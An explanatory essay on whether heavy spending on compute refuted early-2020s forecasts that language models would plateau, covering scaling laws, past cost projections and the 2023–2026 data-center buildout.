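# Did the scale of compute and investment undermine early-2020s forecasts that language models would plateau?

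## What is a plateau forecast, and when could money prove it wrong?

A large language model is a neural network that learns to predict text and can then answer questions, write computer code and carry out tasks. A plateau forecast is a prediction that progress in such models will soon slow sharply or stop. Several researchers and commentators made plateau forecasts in the early 2020s. Some made resource forecasts, predicting that developers would run short of money, chips, electric power or text to train on. Others made method forecasts, predicting that the models would still lack certain abilities no matter how many resources developers had.

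Companies then spent heavily on computing, and the models improved a great deal. That spending may have proved some of the forecasts wrong, but it has no bearing on others. Telling them apart requires some background on how developers build the models and on the formulas that relate a model's size to its performance.

### How developers train a language model

A developer first cuts a very large body of text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words. The model is a long list of adjustable numbers called parameters. In pretraining, the first and usually largest stage of training, the model takes in a stretch of text and assigns a probability to every token that could come next. The training program then adjusts the parameters to make the token that actually came next slightly more probable, and repeats this over billions or trillions of tokens. The model learns whatever helps it predict,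 including grammar and chemistry, without anyone programming these in. *Perplexity and Intelligence* (2026), by Jakub Pachocki, chief scientist at OpenAI, which develops the GPT models, describes this process as training a compressor. Good prediction and good compression are mathematically equivalent, because text to which a model assigns high probability takes fewer bits to store.

The score for this stage is the pretraining loss, which Raschka (2026), in *Pre-training is (still) not plateauing*, explains with the sentence "I really like chocolate". Given the first three words, the model assigns a probability to "chocolate", and the score for that word is the negative natural logarithm of the probability. A probability of one half scores 0.69, one tenth scores 2.30, and certainty scores 0. The loss, also called log-perplexity, is the average of these scores over all the tokens in a test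 text, and lower is better.

Compute is the number of arithmetic operations used to train or run a model, counted in FLOP (floating-point operations). Pretraining takes roughly six operations per parameter per token, so compute grows with both the size of the model and the amount of text. *4 Charts That Show Why AI Progress Is Unlikely to Slow Down* (Henshall, 2023) reports that the Perceptron Mark I, a 1957 neural network that could tell whether a card was marked on the left or the right, needed about 700,000 operations, while OpenAI's GPT-4 needed an estimated 2.1 × 10^25.

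A freshly pretrained model continues text, and post-training then teaches it to follow instructions, reason and use tools. Much of post-training is now reinforcement learning, in which the model attempts tasks and the training program strengthens whatever led to success. According to Raschka, pretraining gives the model knowledge, post-training lets it access that knowledge, and the surrounding software lets it apply it. Post-training also has its own scaling trend. Microsoft AI (2026) designed the reinforcement learning for its model MAI-Thinking-1 to give log-linear gains over many thousands of steps, meaning roughly equal gains each time the number of steps doubles.

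Developers can also spend compute after all training is over. The model can write out pages of intermediate reasoning before it answers a question, or make many attempts and keep the best one. This uses extra compute for every question and leaves the parameters unchanged. Money can therefore go into pretraining, post-training or answering questions, but the famous scaling laws describe only pretraining.

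### The scaling laws

A scaling law is a fitted formula that predicts pretraining loss from model size, amount of data and compute. In *Scaling Laws for Neural Language Models*, Kaplan, McCandlish and colleagues (2020) trained models with 768 to 1.5 billion parameters and found that loss fell along regular curves. With compute well allocated, loss was proportional to compute raised to the power of −0.05, so ten times the compute multiplied the loss by about 0.89. The network's shape, whether deep and narrow or shallow and wide, hardly affected the loss. A laboratory could therefore train a few small models, fit a straight line to their losses on a log-log plot, and estimate the loss of a larger model before paying to train it.

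The line could not go on forever, because a pure power law heads toward zero error and no predictor can foresee human text perfectly. Kaplan and colleagues tried to work out where it would end. Their recipe for efficient training used new data so sparingly that two of their formulas eventually contradicted each other, at around a trillion parameters, a trillion tokens and 8.6 × 10^23 FLOP, give or take a factor of ten. They conjectured that Transformers, the type of model they studied, would reach their maximal performance at this point. The paper that launched the scaling laws therefore contains a plateau forecast, though a very tentative one. GPT-4's training run later used about 24 times the compute in that forecast, which is outside the margin of error.

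The fault lay in how Kaplan and colleagues divided compute between model size and training text. Given ten times the compute, they would have made the model 5.5 times larger and the training text 1.8 times longer. Hoffmann, Borgeaud and colleagues (2022) trained more than 400 models of up to 16 billion parameters for *Training Compute-Optimal Large Language Models*, and found that both should grow by a factor of about 3.2. They traced the error partly to the learning rate schedule, which sets how the parameter adjustments shrink during training. The earlier team had used the same schedule for every run, which made training on less text look worse than it needed to. Most of the earlier runs had also used very small models.

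Hoffmann and colleagues then tested their advice on a large model. Gopher, an existing model, had 280 billion parameters and was trained on 300 billion tokens of text. They used the same amount of compute to train Chinchilla, which had 70 billion parameters, on 1.4 trillion tokens. On MMLU, a set of exam-style questions in 57 subjects, Chinchilla scored 67.6% and Gopher 60.0%. Because the gain required no extra compute, it is a clear example of algorithmic progress, meaning an improvement in methods or data that reaches the same performance with less compute.

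Their formula for the loss is

L(N, D) = E + A/N^a + B/D^b

Here L is the pretraining loss, N is the number of parameters and D is the number of training tokens. E is the loss that even an ideal predictor would have, because text is partly unpredictable. A/N^a is the loss added by the model's limited size, and B/D^b is the loss added by the limited amount of training text. A, B, a and b are constants that researchers fit to the results of training runs.

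The constants in the original paper were slightly wrong. In *Chinchilla Scaling*, Besiroglu, Erdil and colleagues (2024) reconstructed the data from a published plot and found that the fitting program had stopped too early, which the original team confirmed. Their corrected values are E = 1.8172, A = 482.01, a = 0.3478, B = 2085.43 and b = 0.3658. The calculation below uses these values, starts from Chinchilla and splits each increase in compute equally between parameters and tokens.

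| Training compute | Parameters | Tokens | Loss | Distance above E |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chinchilla (5.9 × 10^23 FLOP) | 70 billion | 1.4 trillion | 1.974 | 0.157 |
| 10 times more | 221 billion | 4.4 trillion | 1.921 | 0.104 |
| 100 times more | 700 billion | 14 trillion | 1.886 | 0.069 |

The first tenfold increase lowers the loss by 0.053 and the next one by 0.035. The average probability (a geometric mean) that the model assigns to the correct token rises from 13.9% to 14.6% and then to 15.2%, with a ceiling of about 16.2%. The second increase takes ten times as many extra operations as the first, so each extra operation lowers the loss by about a fifteenth as much.

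The last row is only a rough estimate. It extrapolates far beyond the models used to fit the constants, and the standard error on E is 0.03, nearly as large as the whole gain from the second increase. The formula describes the slope much better than it locates the floor. It has still held up well. *Ambiguous Fits* (2026) describes the method behind it as still widely used, and *Skaling* (2026) found that the formula fits newer sets of training runs closely, although a rival formula usually extrapolates better.

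### Why the loss does not reveal which abilities will appear

Gains as small as those in the table can include large improvements in ability, so they don't establish a plateau. Loss is an average over every token, and most tokens have little to do with any ability that people care about. Suppose that one token in a thousand is the answer to a sum, and that a model goes from giving the right answer a probability of 1% to getting it right almost every time. Its average loss falls by less than 0.005, but anyone using the model would say that it had learned arithmetic. Kaplan and colleagues made the same point in 2020: "Smooth quantitative change can mask major qualitative improvements." They compared it to economic growth, where the smooth total doesn't show which inventions contributed to it.

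In one real example, Chinchilla had a lower loss than Gopher on every part of a large and varied test collection. Of the 57 MMLU subjects, it did better in 51, the same in two and worse in four: college mathematics, econometrics, formal logic and moral scenarios. The loss formula could not have predicted which four. A panel of 73 forecasters also underestimated progress on the overall score. They expected the best model of June 2023 to score 63.4%, and Chinchilla beat that more than a year early.

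Loss is a fair guide to a model's general ability but a poor guide to any particular ability, and method forecasts are nearly always about particular abilities. *Compression Represents Intelligence Linearly* (2024) compared a range of models and found that average benchmark scores rise almost in a straight line with how well a model compresses text. But when OpenAI published its models' losses in November 2026, the AI theorist Eliezer Yudkowsky remarked that nobody on Earth had predicted which capabilities would appear at which level of loss. Zvi Mowshowitz quotes the remark in *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence* (2026), on his blog Don't Worry About the Vase.

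*Predicting AGI by the Turing Test* (Liu, 2024) is one attempt to make the conversion anyway. It follows a method that treats loss as a measure of how long a machine's text can pass for human before a judge notices. Longer imitation needs lower loss, which needs more compute. By this method, a scaled-up GPT that produced human-like science papers would cost about 200 years of the world's economic output. The weak step is equating doing science with imitating scientists undetectably, since a model could write a correct and useful paper in a style that any judge would recognize as a machine's within a paragraph.

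Models can also become more capable without a lower pretraining loss. In *At fixed perplexity, open weight models improve*, Ivanov examined 19 reasoning models with downloadable parameters, released between January 2025 and July 2026. Ivanov measured their ability with the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI), a single score that the research group Epoch AI builds from many benchmarks. Among models with equal pretraining loss, the ECI rose by 6.9 points a year, compared with 13.3 points a year for the best open models overall. If these figures are right, models improved about half as fast as the open frontier without any reduction in loss, and post-training is the obvious candidate to explain that improvement.

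Loss can also fall faster without a matching jump in ability. Cotra and Denain (2026), in *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss*, found that the loss of OpenAI's models on a fixed sample of the company's own code began to fall about seven times faster in early 2026. The Swedish news site Techkoll reports in *METR föreslår förklaring till glappet mellan Open AI:s perplexitet och kapacitetsmåtten* (2026) that the ECI shows no such acceleration. Researchers at METR, an independent evaluator of AI models, hypothesize that models differ in how well they use additional output.

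A model's loss also depends on how its developer splits text into tokens and on which text is used for the test, so two companies' figures may not be comparable. Magnusson, Bhagia and colleagues (2023) built a test from 546 kinds of English text and code because they did not want to assume that a model's fit to one kind carries over to the others. Ivanov's results are more reassuring because losses on mixtures of web text, code and miscellaneous writing correlated strongly across the 19 models.

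### Four things that "plateau" can mean

People use "plateau" for at least four claims, and the same evidence bears on them very differently. Extra spending can refute a forecast only if the forecaster assumed that nobody would spend the money or said that the money would bring no improvement.

The simplest plateau forecast is that progress will slow because the inputs to training stop growing. Training might become too expensive, chip factories might fail to keep up, or the text might run out. The 2020 and 2022 projections about the rising cost of computing are forecasts of this kind. Larger training runs after the predicted date are enough to refute such a forecast, even if the resulting models disappoint. If the expected constraint was money, more investment removes it directly. If the constraint was physical, the money must first produce the missing input, which isn't always possible.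 A company can pay for a power station, but it can't increase the amount of text people wrote in the past. A forecast that progress will slow if budgets stop growing is conditional, so it remains untested while budgets keep growing.

Other people mean that each increase in scale improves a model less. For pretraining loss this is hardly a forecast, since it follows from the scaling laws, and Kaplan and colleagues wrote in 2020 that power laws bring diminishing returns. Yet Henshall quotes Jaime Sevilla, the director of Epoch AI, as saying that people realized around 2010 that with bigger models "you will actually not get diminishing returns". Both descriptions can fit the same curve. In the table above, every tenfold increase removes about a third of the remaining gap between the loss and its floor. Progress looks steady when counted in multiples, but each step costs ten times as much as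 the last and lowers the loss by less.

Spending cannot refute the version of the forecast stated in dollars, because it only moves the developer further along the curve. To refute it, loss would have to fall further than the curve allows for a given amount of compute. Better methods or data can achieve this, as Chinchilla did with Gopher's compute budget. An extreme version, that the next tenfold increase will bring no improvement, is easier to test because a developer can pay for the run and check the result. Shrinking returns can also end the growth of inputs. Sevilla expected developers to keep raising their spending until more compute improved performance only slightly, and then to let compute grow only as fast as its price fell.

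Method forecasters often make a bolder claim, that language models will never reach a certain ability however large they become. A single model with the ability refutes that claim, however much it cost to build, provided that the forecaster named the ability and a test for it beforehand. A failed test doesn't prove the claim, because a model ten times larger might pass. Disputes arise when a model gains the ability with assistance, such as heavy reinforcement learning and a calculator. Whether it still counts as a language model depends on the forecaster's definition, and a forecaster who never wrote one down can argue either way.

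The mildest claim is that scaling alone is not enough and that a further idea is needed. The cognitive scientist Gary Marcus made a similar argument in a 2022 essay. This is by far the hardest of the four claims to refute. A developer would have to take an old training recipe, increase only the compute and text, and obtain the ability that was supposed to be out of reach. Companies have little reason to run that experiment at full size, because leaving their best methods out of a very expensive training run would waste money. In practice, larger models also get better data, better designs and more post-training, so any success has several possible causes. Large budgets make these causes harder to separate, since they pay for researchers and experiments as well as chips. If a company spends a billion dollars on research and finds the missing idea, money did produce the progress, but the forecaster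 was still right that an idea was missing.

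## Why did some researchers expect computing costs to stop progress?

Between 2012 and 2018, the compute used in the largest AI training runs grew far faster than the price of computing fell, so each record-breaking run cost much more than the last. Several researchers calculated how long this could continue, and most estimated a few years. Others found that the amount of compute needed for each improvement in performance was rising steeply.

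### The 2018 trend and the first dispute about it

The growth rate came from OpenAI's *AlexNet to AlphaGo Zero* (2018), better known as *AI and Compute*. OpenAI's researchers estimated the compute used to produce well-known results, from AlexNet, the 2012 image classifier that made neural networks popular, to AlphaGo Zero, which taught itself the board game Go. Where a paper gave enough detail, they counted the additions and multiplications. Otherwise they multiplied the number of chips by their speed and the training time, and assumed that the chips usually ran at about a third of full speed. They aimed for accuracy within a factor of two or three, which is precise enough to show a 300,000-fold increase. They found that the compute used in the largest training runs had doubled every 3.4 months, or grown more than tenfold a year.

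Better chips explained only part of this growth. Most of it came from researchers finding ways to use more chips at once and being willing to pay for them. OpenAI thought the trend could last "several more years" because the largest runs used hardware worth only a few million dollars, while the world spent about $1 trillion a year on hardware. It also acknowledged that cost would eventually limit the trend.

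Carey (2018), in *Interpreting AI compute trends*, tried to estimate when that limit would be reached. Carey estimated that AlphaGo Zero had cost about $10 million, including preliminary runs. Compute was growing tenfold in about a year, while its price took 4 to 12 years to fall tenfold, so the cost of the largest experiment was growing tenfold every 1.1 to 1.4 years. A company willing to spend $20 billion, roughly the annual research budget of Amazon or Google, could fund that growth for about four years. The US government could fund it for five or six years if it spent 1% of GDP, as it had on the Manhattan Project. Even chips a thousand times cheaper than expected would add only three or four years.

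Greg Brockman of OpenAI had told a congressional committee that the company expected the trend to continue for five years with existing hardware technology. Carey called this a bold prediction, but thought something remarkable might happen before the money ran out. If the trend lasted just 3.5 more years, the largest experiment would use more compute than a middling estimate of what it would take to simulate a human brain for 18 years.

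Garfinkel drew a gloomier conclusion in *Reinterpreting "AI and Compute"*, another guest post for the research group AI Impacts. People already had some idea of how impressive recent AI was. If it had taken far more compute than they realized, each unit of compute had produced less progress than they thought, and growth would be harder to sustain. Garfinkel argued that without some major change, progress would slow fairly soon and leave AI at an underwhelming level. In other sciences, such as drug discovery, people usually see fast-growing research budgets as a reason to worry about future progress, and Garfinkel saw no obvious reason to treat AI differently. The argument is reasonable, but it depends on knowing how much progress the compute had produced, and in 2018 people mostly judged that by how impressive the results looked.

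### How much compute does a lower error rate need?

In *The Computational Limits of Deep Learning*, Thompson, Greenewald and colleagues (2020) set out to measure how much performance improves with more computing power. They began with a theoretical argument that the computing power needed for better performance must rise steeply, even in the best case. They then examined 1,058 papers in five areas: image classification, object detection, question answering, machine translation and named-entity recognition (finding the names of people, places and organizations in text).

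Suppose a developer wants to reduce a model's error by a factor of k. In general, statistical error falls at best with the square root of the number of training examples, so the developer needs k² times as many examples. The model also has to grow, because deep learning often works well when a model has more parameters than training examples. Noisy Student, the best image classifier at the time, had 480 million parameters and 1.2 million labeled images. If the number of parameters must grow in proportion to the number of examples, it also rises by a factor of k². Training compute is proportional to the product of the two, so it rises by a factor of k⁴. Halving the error therefore takes at least 16 times as much compute, and reducing it tenfold takes at least 10,000 times as much.

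Thompson and colleagues illustrated this rough argument with linear regression. They simulated a problem with 1,000 possible variables, of which only ten mattered. A model given the right ten variables needed 15 observations to reach a certain accuracy, while a flexible model that considered all 1,000 needed 1,500. Regularization, which discourages needless complexity, reduced this to 175 observations but saved much less computation. Flexibility lets a model find patterns that experts have missed, but it also requires computation for all the useless variables.

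Real systems needed more compute than the theoretical minimum. On ImageNet, a standard test in which a model sorts photographs into 1,000 categories, compute grew as about the ninth power of performance, defined as one divided by the error rate. The 95% confidence interval ran from the seventh power to nearly the fourteenth. At the ninth power, halving the error rate takes 512 times the compute. *Deep Learning's Diminishing Returns*, a 2021 magazine article by Thompson, Greenewald and colleagues, reported that NASNet-A, a 2018 model, had half of AlexNet's error rate and used more than 1,000 times the compute. Better hardware accounted for only a sixfold increase, and the rest came from using more chips or running them longer.

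Language models seem to need a smaller increase in compute for a similar improvement. The corrected Chinchilla formula implies that halving the distance between a model's loss and its floor takes about 50 times the compute, equivalent to a power of about 5.6. The comparison is loose because an error rate and a loss are different quantities. The ImageNet figure also comes from models that different teams built in different ways, and compute explained only 43% of the variation. Errors in the compute estimates tend to flatten a fitted line, which raises the implied power.

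### The $100 billion image classifier

Thompson and colleagues then extended their curves to estimate what better scores would cost. They used two types of curve, which they called polynomial and exponential. The table gives their first target in each area and their second target for ImageNet.

| Benchmark | Best error rate in 2020 | Target | Cost on the polynomial curve | Cost on the exponential curve |
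|---|---|---|---|---|
| ImageNet (image classification) | 11.5% | 5% | $10^11 | $10^19 |
| ImageNet (image classification) | 11.5% | 1% | $10^20 | $10^112 |
| MS COCO (object detection) | 46.7% | 30% | $10^15 | $10^21 |
| SQuAD 1.1 (question answering) | 4.6% | 2% | $10^7 | $10^15 |
| CoNLL 2003 (named entities) | 6.5% | 2% | $10^35 | $10^74 |
| WMT 2014 (English to French) | 54.4% | 30% | $10^15 | $10^22 |

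On the polynomial curve for ImageNet, a tenfold increase in compute multiplies the error rate by about 0.85, however low the error already is. On the exponential curve, it adds about 0.87 to the reciprocal of the error rate. The two curves give similar results near the 2020 record. Starting from an error rate of 11.5%, ten times the compute gives 9.8% on the polynomial curve and 10.5% on the exponential one. But cutting the error from 5% to 1%, which raises its reciprocal from 20 to 100, takes about ten tenfold increases on the polynomial curve and about 92 on the exponential one. Both curves fit the available data about equally well, so researchers could not tell from the data which one future progress would follow.

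The estimates also drew on far fewer than the 1,058 papers, because most did not report enough about their computing. The ninth-power estimate used 51 models. The cost estimates used a cruder measure, the number of chips multiplied by their speed and running time, and the ImageNet curve for that measure used only 13 models.

The best-known estimate depends heavily on which exponent is used. Going from an 11.5% error rate to 5% is a 2.3-fold improvement. If compute rises with the ninth power of improvement, that would take about 1,800 times the compute. Thompson and colleagues gave a figure of 100,000 times, which matches the roughly fourteenth power they found with the cruder measure. With a starting cost of about $1 million, reaching the target would cost around $2 billion at the ninth power, instead of $100 billion. A large technology company could pay $2 billion if it badly wanted a better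 image classifier. The magazine article gives the ninth power and the $100 billion within a few paragraphs of each other, so a reader would naturally assume that one was calculated from the other.

Neither publication predicted that anyone would spend these sums. The 2020 paper warned that deep learning could not reach the targets "along current trends" and would need much more efficient methods. In 2021 Thompson and colleagues wrote that it would be unreasonable to assume researchers would follow the curve to such an extreme. They expected researchers either to find more efficient methods or to abandon the problems, in which case progress would "languish". This forecast was conditional, so progress that used better methods can't refute it.

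The 2020 paper included a rough estimate of how quickly algorithms were improving. On ImageNet, three years of improvement helped about as much as a tenfold increase in compute. At that pace, better algorithms alone would close a 100,000-fold gap in compute in 15 years. Thompson and colleagues doubted that the gains would apply fully to the most advanced systems, and they suspected that finding better algorithms might itself require more compute.

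### What happened to the targets

The magazine article's graph extended the past trend in ImageNet scores to a 5% error rate in 2025. Image classifiers appear to have fallen well short of that. When the team revised *The Computational Limits of Deep Learning*, they named a newer model, CoCa, as the best image classifier. Its error rate was about 9%, and no widely reported system seems to have reached 5% by the end of 2025. The warning about ImageNet therefore holds up, although nobody spent $100 billion to test the cost estimate.

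The missed target does not mean that AI plateaued. Some of the other targets were poor measures of ability. For translation, the "error rate" is 100 minus the BLEU score, which measures how closely the wording matches a human reference translation. According to the paper's appendix, even a human translator may not get a perfect score, because there are many good ways to translate a sentence. The second translation target, an error rate of 10%, would require a system to reproduce the reference almost word for word. The paper's estimate of $10^35 for reaching that target is therefore a very poor guide to the cost of good translation.

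Question answering had a similar problem. The best system's F1 score, which measures overlap with the accepted answers, was already about 95.4, compared with the 91.2 listed for humans in the appendix. Much of the remaining error may have been disagreement about where an answer begins and ends. Unlike the Chinchilla formula, the fitted curves had no floor, so they implied that enough compute could remove this kind of error too.

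### When would one training run cost more than US GDP?

Lohn and Musser (2022) returned to affordability in *AI and Compute*, a paper for Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET). They extended the 2018 trend and priced it at the rates Google charged for its chips. They measured compute in petaFLOPS-days, each of which is about 8.6 × 10^19 operations and cost roughly $450. GPT-3, OpenAI's 2020 language model, needed about 3,600 petaFLOPS-days. That comes to $1.65 million if the chips always run at full speed, though they thought $4.6 million was more realistic.

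By the end of 2021, the trend called for a model that used just over a million petaFLOPS-days. Nobody had built one, but it would have cost more than $450 million. From there the cost doubles every 3.4 months:

| Date | Cost of one training run on the trend | What the sum had paid for |
|---|---|---|
| End of 2021 | $450 million | |
| October 2022 | $3.5 billion | The National Ignition Facility, a US laser fusion laboratory |
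| May 2023 | $13.25 billion | The search for the Higgs boson |
| October 2024 | $450 billion | A year of the Apollo program, at the same share of today's GDP |
| June 2026 | More than US GDP | |

Cheaper chips barely change these dates. If a dollar buys twice as much compute every four years, costs double about every 3.7 months instead of every 3.4, and the date when a run would cost more than US GDP moves from June to November 2026. If a dollar buys twice as much every two years, which was faster than the recent trend, the date moves to May 2027. A sudden tenfold drop in the price of compute would delay the date by only 11 months, because compute use grows tenfold in that time if the trend continues.

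The dates depend much more on how fast compute grows. If it had doubled every six months from the end of 2021, with no fall in chip prices, a training run would not have cost as much as US GDP until around the end of 2029. Lohn and Musser expected the growth of compute to slow. They suspected that it had already begun to, because GPT-3 had used less than a fifth of the compute needed to stay on trend.

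### Chips and the traffic between them

The supply of chips could limit training even if the budget was large enough. Lohn and Musser estimated from sales figures that about 35 million AI chips went into data centers each year, and thought this was probably too high. Even so, by December 2025 a single model on the trend would have needed all of these chips for three years. If their supply estimate was off by a factor of ten, the date would move by only a year.

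These researchers treated the supply of computing power as roughly fixed. According to Epoch AI's *AI chip production*, however, the total computing capacity of AI chips has grown about 3.3-fold a year since 2022, so money can evidently produce more chips. Still, the 2018 trend required more than tenfold growth every year, so it would have exceeded this growing supply too.

Their third concern was communication between chips. The largest models no longer fitted on one chip, so developers had to divide them across many. One copy of Megatron-Turing NLG, a model with 530 billion parameters, occupied 280 chips in 35 servers. Each layer of the network was spread over eight chips, and eight copies trained on different parts of the data at the same time. The chips constantly exchanged results, and the delays grew with the number of chips. Lohn and Musser called this traffic arguably the main obstacle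 to larger models, and reported that some experts doubted whether developers could divide the work much further. They gave no date for this limit, so it is harder to test than the others.

These researchers expected better algorithms to help, but not to make up the whole difference. In 2018 a developer could match AlexNet's 2012 performance with one twenty-fifth of the original compute. Over the same period, the compute used in the largest training runs grew 300,000-fold. Efficiency was already improving quickly, but it would have to improve much faster to replace that growth.

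### What Lohn and Musser got right

Lohn and Musser correctly predicted that the trend would break within two or three years. When GPT-4 came out in March 2023, the trend projected roughly 80 times the compute that GPT-4 is estimated to have used. They also predicted that growth would probably slow rather than stop abruptly, and wrote that "AI progress will not grind to a halt."

The report made a decent guess about GPT-4. It assumed that GPT-4 would have 100 times as many parameters as GPT-3 and estimated that training would take at least 450,000 petaFLOPS-days and cost about $200 million. A later estimate of GPT-4's training compute is equivalent to about 240,000 petaFLOPS-days. The report also judged that a national government could afford a model costing over $2 billion, which would need only 0.2% of a year's supply of chips. These estimates don't support reading the report as a forecast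 that AI would soon stop improving.

Their prediction of what would replace the trend looks weaker. They expected progress to depend far more on efficiency than on "massive increases in compute usage", and advised governments to invest in talented researchers rather than just trying to outspend rivals. They also expected developers to shift from training ever-larger general models to adapting existing ones for particular uses. They thought GPT-4's slow arrival might be a sign of this shift, but it was released 14 months after their report, and companies went on to spend far more on computing.

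Researchers still make the same basic argument, but with later dates. *Slowdown After 2028* starts from training compute growing about 3.55-fold a year, which depends on rising budgets. Once budgets stop rising, growth comes only from cheaper computing and falls to about 1.4-fold a year. Repeating an increase that took six years with growing budgets would then take 22. The arithmetic is sound, as it was in 2018, but the forecast still depends on a guess about the most that investors will pay.

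### Would a trillion-dollar model be worth it?

In a later CSET report, *Scaling AI*, Lohn (2023) estimated how much more spending would improve models, using OpenAI's published results on how often models of different sizes wrote working solutions to programming problems. Lohn assumed that GPT-4 had cost $100 million and converted each model's compute into dollars. A $10 million model would succeed 64% of the time and a $100 million model 74%. Extending the curve gave about 80% for $1 billion and 91% for $1 trillion.

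These returns may look terrible partly because of the test. The curve came from just 23 problems, all from the third-easiest of six levels of difficulty. No model can score more than 100%, so gains on an easy test must shrink as scores approach the top, even if the same models are improving rapidly on harder problems. The change also looks larger when measured by the failure rate, which fell from 26% to 9%. Lohn partly allowed for this, noting that a small improvement in performance might "unlock" a valuable or dangerous ability.

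The same report contains better evidence against relying on scale alone. A team had already set a record of 94.4% on the full set of programming problems by using GPT-4 more cleverly. Lohn estimated that reaching that score through scale alone would have cost over a quadrillion dollars. This suggests that better methods can be worth far more than larger training runs, and it shows why a curve for one fixed method is a bad guide to what AI will be able to do.

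The scaling laws already imply shrinking returns, so *Scaling 'Diminishing Returns'*, a short blog post, argues that "diminishing returns" should mean results worse than those laws predict. By that standard Lohn had found nothing new, because the curve was a scaling law and GPT-4's performance was close to it.

Lohn also thought the shrinking returns were already discouraging developers. Growth in the compute of the largest models had slowed, and the gaps between OpenAI's GPT releases had lengthened from about 250 days to 500 and then 1,000. OpenAI had said it was not yet training GPT-5. If the gaps had kept doubling, GPT-5 would have appeared in late 2028. OpenAI released it in August 2025, about 880 days after GPT-4.

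## How much was actually spent, and how long can spending keep growing?

Lohn wrote in 2023 that growth in the largest models had slowed, and CSET's *Summary of Scaling AI* says demand for them also seemed to be weakening then. But companies were already buying chips much faster by the time Lohn's report came out.

### What set off the spending

Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute (yet)* (2026) dates the investment boom from November 2022, when OpenAI released ChatGPT, a program that lets anyone converse with a language model. Language models soon had hundreds of millions of users and billions of dollars in revenue. Nvidia, the leading maker of AI chips, more than quadrupled its AI sales in 2023. Epoch AI estimates that the computing power of the chips sold each quarter grew about sixfold that year and has grown about 2.5-fold a year since 2024.

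Five American companies have led the buildout: Alphabet (Google's owner), Amazon, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle. Their capital expenditure, or spending on long-lived assets such as chips and buildings, has grown about 70% a year since OpenAI released GPT-4 in March 2023, according to Epoch AI's *Hyperscaler capex has quadrupled since GPT-4's release*. Epoch AI relies on regulatory filings because each company defines capital expenditure in its own way. The total was close to half a trillion dollars in 2025. *Big Tech Now Spends More on AI Than It Brings In* (Ehsan, 2026) reports that the five spent another $556.9 billion in the first nine months of 2026, mostly on AI data centers.

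In *Follow the CAPEX*, Fitzgerald (2026) leaves out Oracle and finds that the other four companies spent $210 billion in the third quarter of 2026, 84% more than a year earlier. The four expect to spend $720 billion to $740 billion over the whole year, and Fitzgerald thinks they will probably spend $1 trillion in 2027.

Large companies could afford to start spending quickly because they had a lot of idle cash. In 2021, S&P 500 companies held 3.3 times their annual capital expenditure in cash, three times the ratio at the peak of the dot-com boom (S&P Global, 2026). The five big spenders accounted for 13% of the index's capital expenditure in 2020 and 30% in 2025, and analysts expect their share to reach 52% by 2028.

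The cost forecasters compared training runs with projects that had no paying customers, such as Apollo and the search for the Higgs boson. They did not anticipate spending on data centers that also earn revenue. A data center can train a model one month and run it for customers the next, so its owner doesn't have to justify its whole cost as the cost of one experiment. Epoch AI reports that Anthropic, which develops the Claude models, increased its annualized revenue from $9 billion to $30 billion in the first quarter of 2026.

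### What one training run costs

Totals like these are a poor guide to the cost of any one model. The table shows three of the largest training runs of their time. The last column compares each with the 2018 trend, in which compute doubled every 3.4 months.

| Model | Release | Training compute (FLOP) | PetaFLOPS-days | Shortfall from the 2018 trend |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3 | Mid-2020 | 3.1 × 10^23 | 3,640 | About 5-fold |
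| GPT-4 | March 2023 | 2.1 × 10^25 | 240,000 | About 80-fold |
| Grok 4 | July 2025 | 5 × 10^26 | 5.8 million | About 1,000-fold |

Training compute grew about 1,600-fold in the five years between GPT-3 and xAI's Grok 4, or a little over fourfold a year. Epoch AI's *Trends in AI*, updated in November 2026, draws on more models and estimates that compute has grown fivefold a year since 2020, with a 90% confidence interval of fourfold to sixfold. It puts the growth in training costs at 3.5-fold a year and lists Grok 4 as the largest known training run.

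xAI has not published what the run cost. At the 2021 price that Lohn and Musser used, about $450 per petaFLOPS-day, it would have come to $2.6 billion. Computing has become much cheaper since then, although real chips never run at full speed, so about $1 billion is a reasonable guess. It could be wrong by a factor of two or three.

OpenAI reportedly spent $16 billion on rented computing in 2025. Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer* (2026) estimates that about half of OpenAI's compute that year went to serving users and half to research and training. In 2024, most of the research and training compute went to experiments and the rest to final training runs. If the same was true in 2025, OpenAI's final training runs that year cost less than $4 billion in total.

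A single training run costing about $1 billion would equal roughly 0.2% of what the five companies spent on capital projects in 2025, so even a very wasteful run would barely change the total.

No one has publicly confirmed a larger run than Grok 4's in the 17 months since its release. If the fivefold trend had continued, the record would now be about 5 × 10^27 FLOP. Developers keep these figures secret, so larger runs may well exist, and Epoch AI acknowledges that it has little data on closed models after early 2025. But Anthropic stated in December 2026 that it had trained most of that year's Claude models with less than 10^26 FLOP. The fivefold rate describes 2020 to early 2025 fairly well, but it is closer to a guess for the period since then.

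A shortage of chips explains part of the delay. Josh You, an analyst at Epoch AI, told the news site Transformer that OpenAI had about 500,000 AI chips at the start of 2025. A run of 10^27 FLOP would have occupied at least 200,000 of them, and probably about half the total, for three months. OpenAI also needed those chips to serve its users and test new methods, and he thought using so many for one run would have been "pretty irresponsible". He did not expect a pretraining run of that size until 2027.

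### Where the rest of the money goes

Epoch AI measures computing capacity in H100-equivalents, where one unit is the capacity of a single H100, Nvidia's main AI chip of 2023. By the end of 2025, manufacturers had sold about 20 million H100-equivalents. OpenAI was using about 1.7 million, and the five best-equipped AI developers together probably used less than half of the chips in operation. Other chips ran smaller companies' models, generated images and video, or selected posts for Instagram feeds.

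Part of the money has not yet bought any computing. Axios' *AI's compute wars* (2026) reports that some capital expenditure goes to leases and power contracts for future data centers, and some to maintaining existing systems.

Still, the chips are arriving. In the third quarter of 2026, Broadcom shipped Google's own AI chips with the combined computing power of 2 million H100s, according to Epoch AI's *Data Insights*. OpenAI's total computing power at the end of 2025 was less than that. The growth in chip supply also fits the growth in spending. If spending rises 70% a year and each dollar buys 49% more computing power annually, new capacity should grow 1.70 × 1.49 ≈ 2.5-fold a year, which is the rate Epoch AI measures.

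The 15 million H100 equivalents counted in January 2026 need more than 10 gigawatts of electricity, about twice what New York City uses, according to The Decoder's *Global AI compute hits 15 million H100 equivalents, Epoch AI finds*. OpenAI's share grew from 0.2 gigawatts at the end of 2023 to 1.9 gigawatts two years later. The largest known data center, Colossus 2 in Memphis, Tennessee, has a capacity of 1.5 million H100 equivalents. Epoch AI finds that the record for a single site has doubled every seven months since August 2024.

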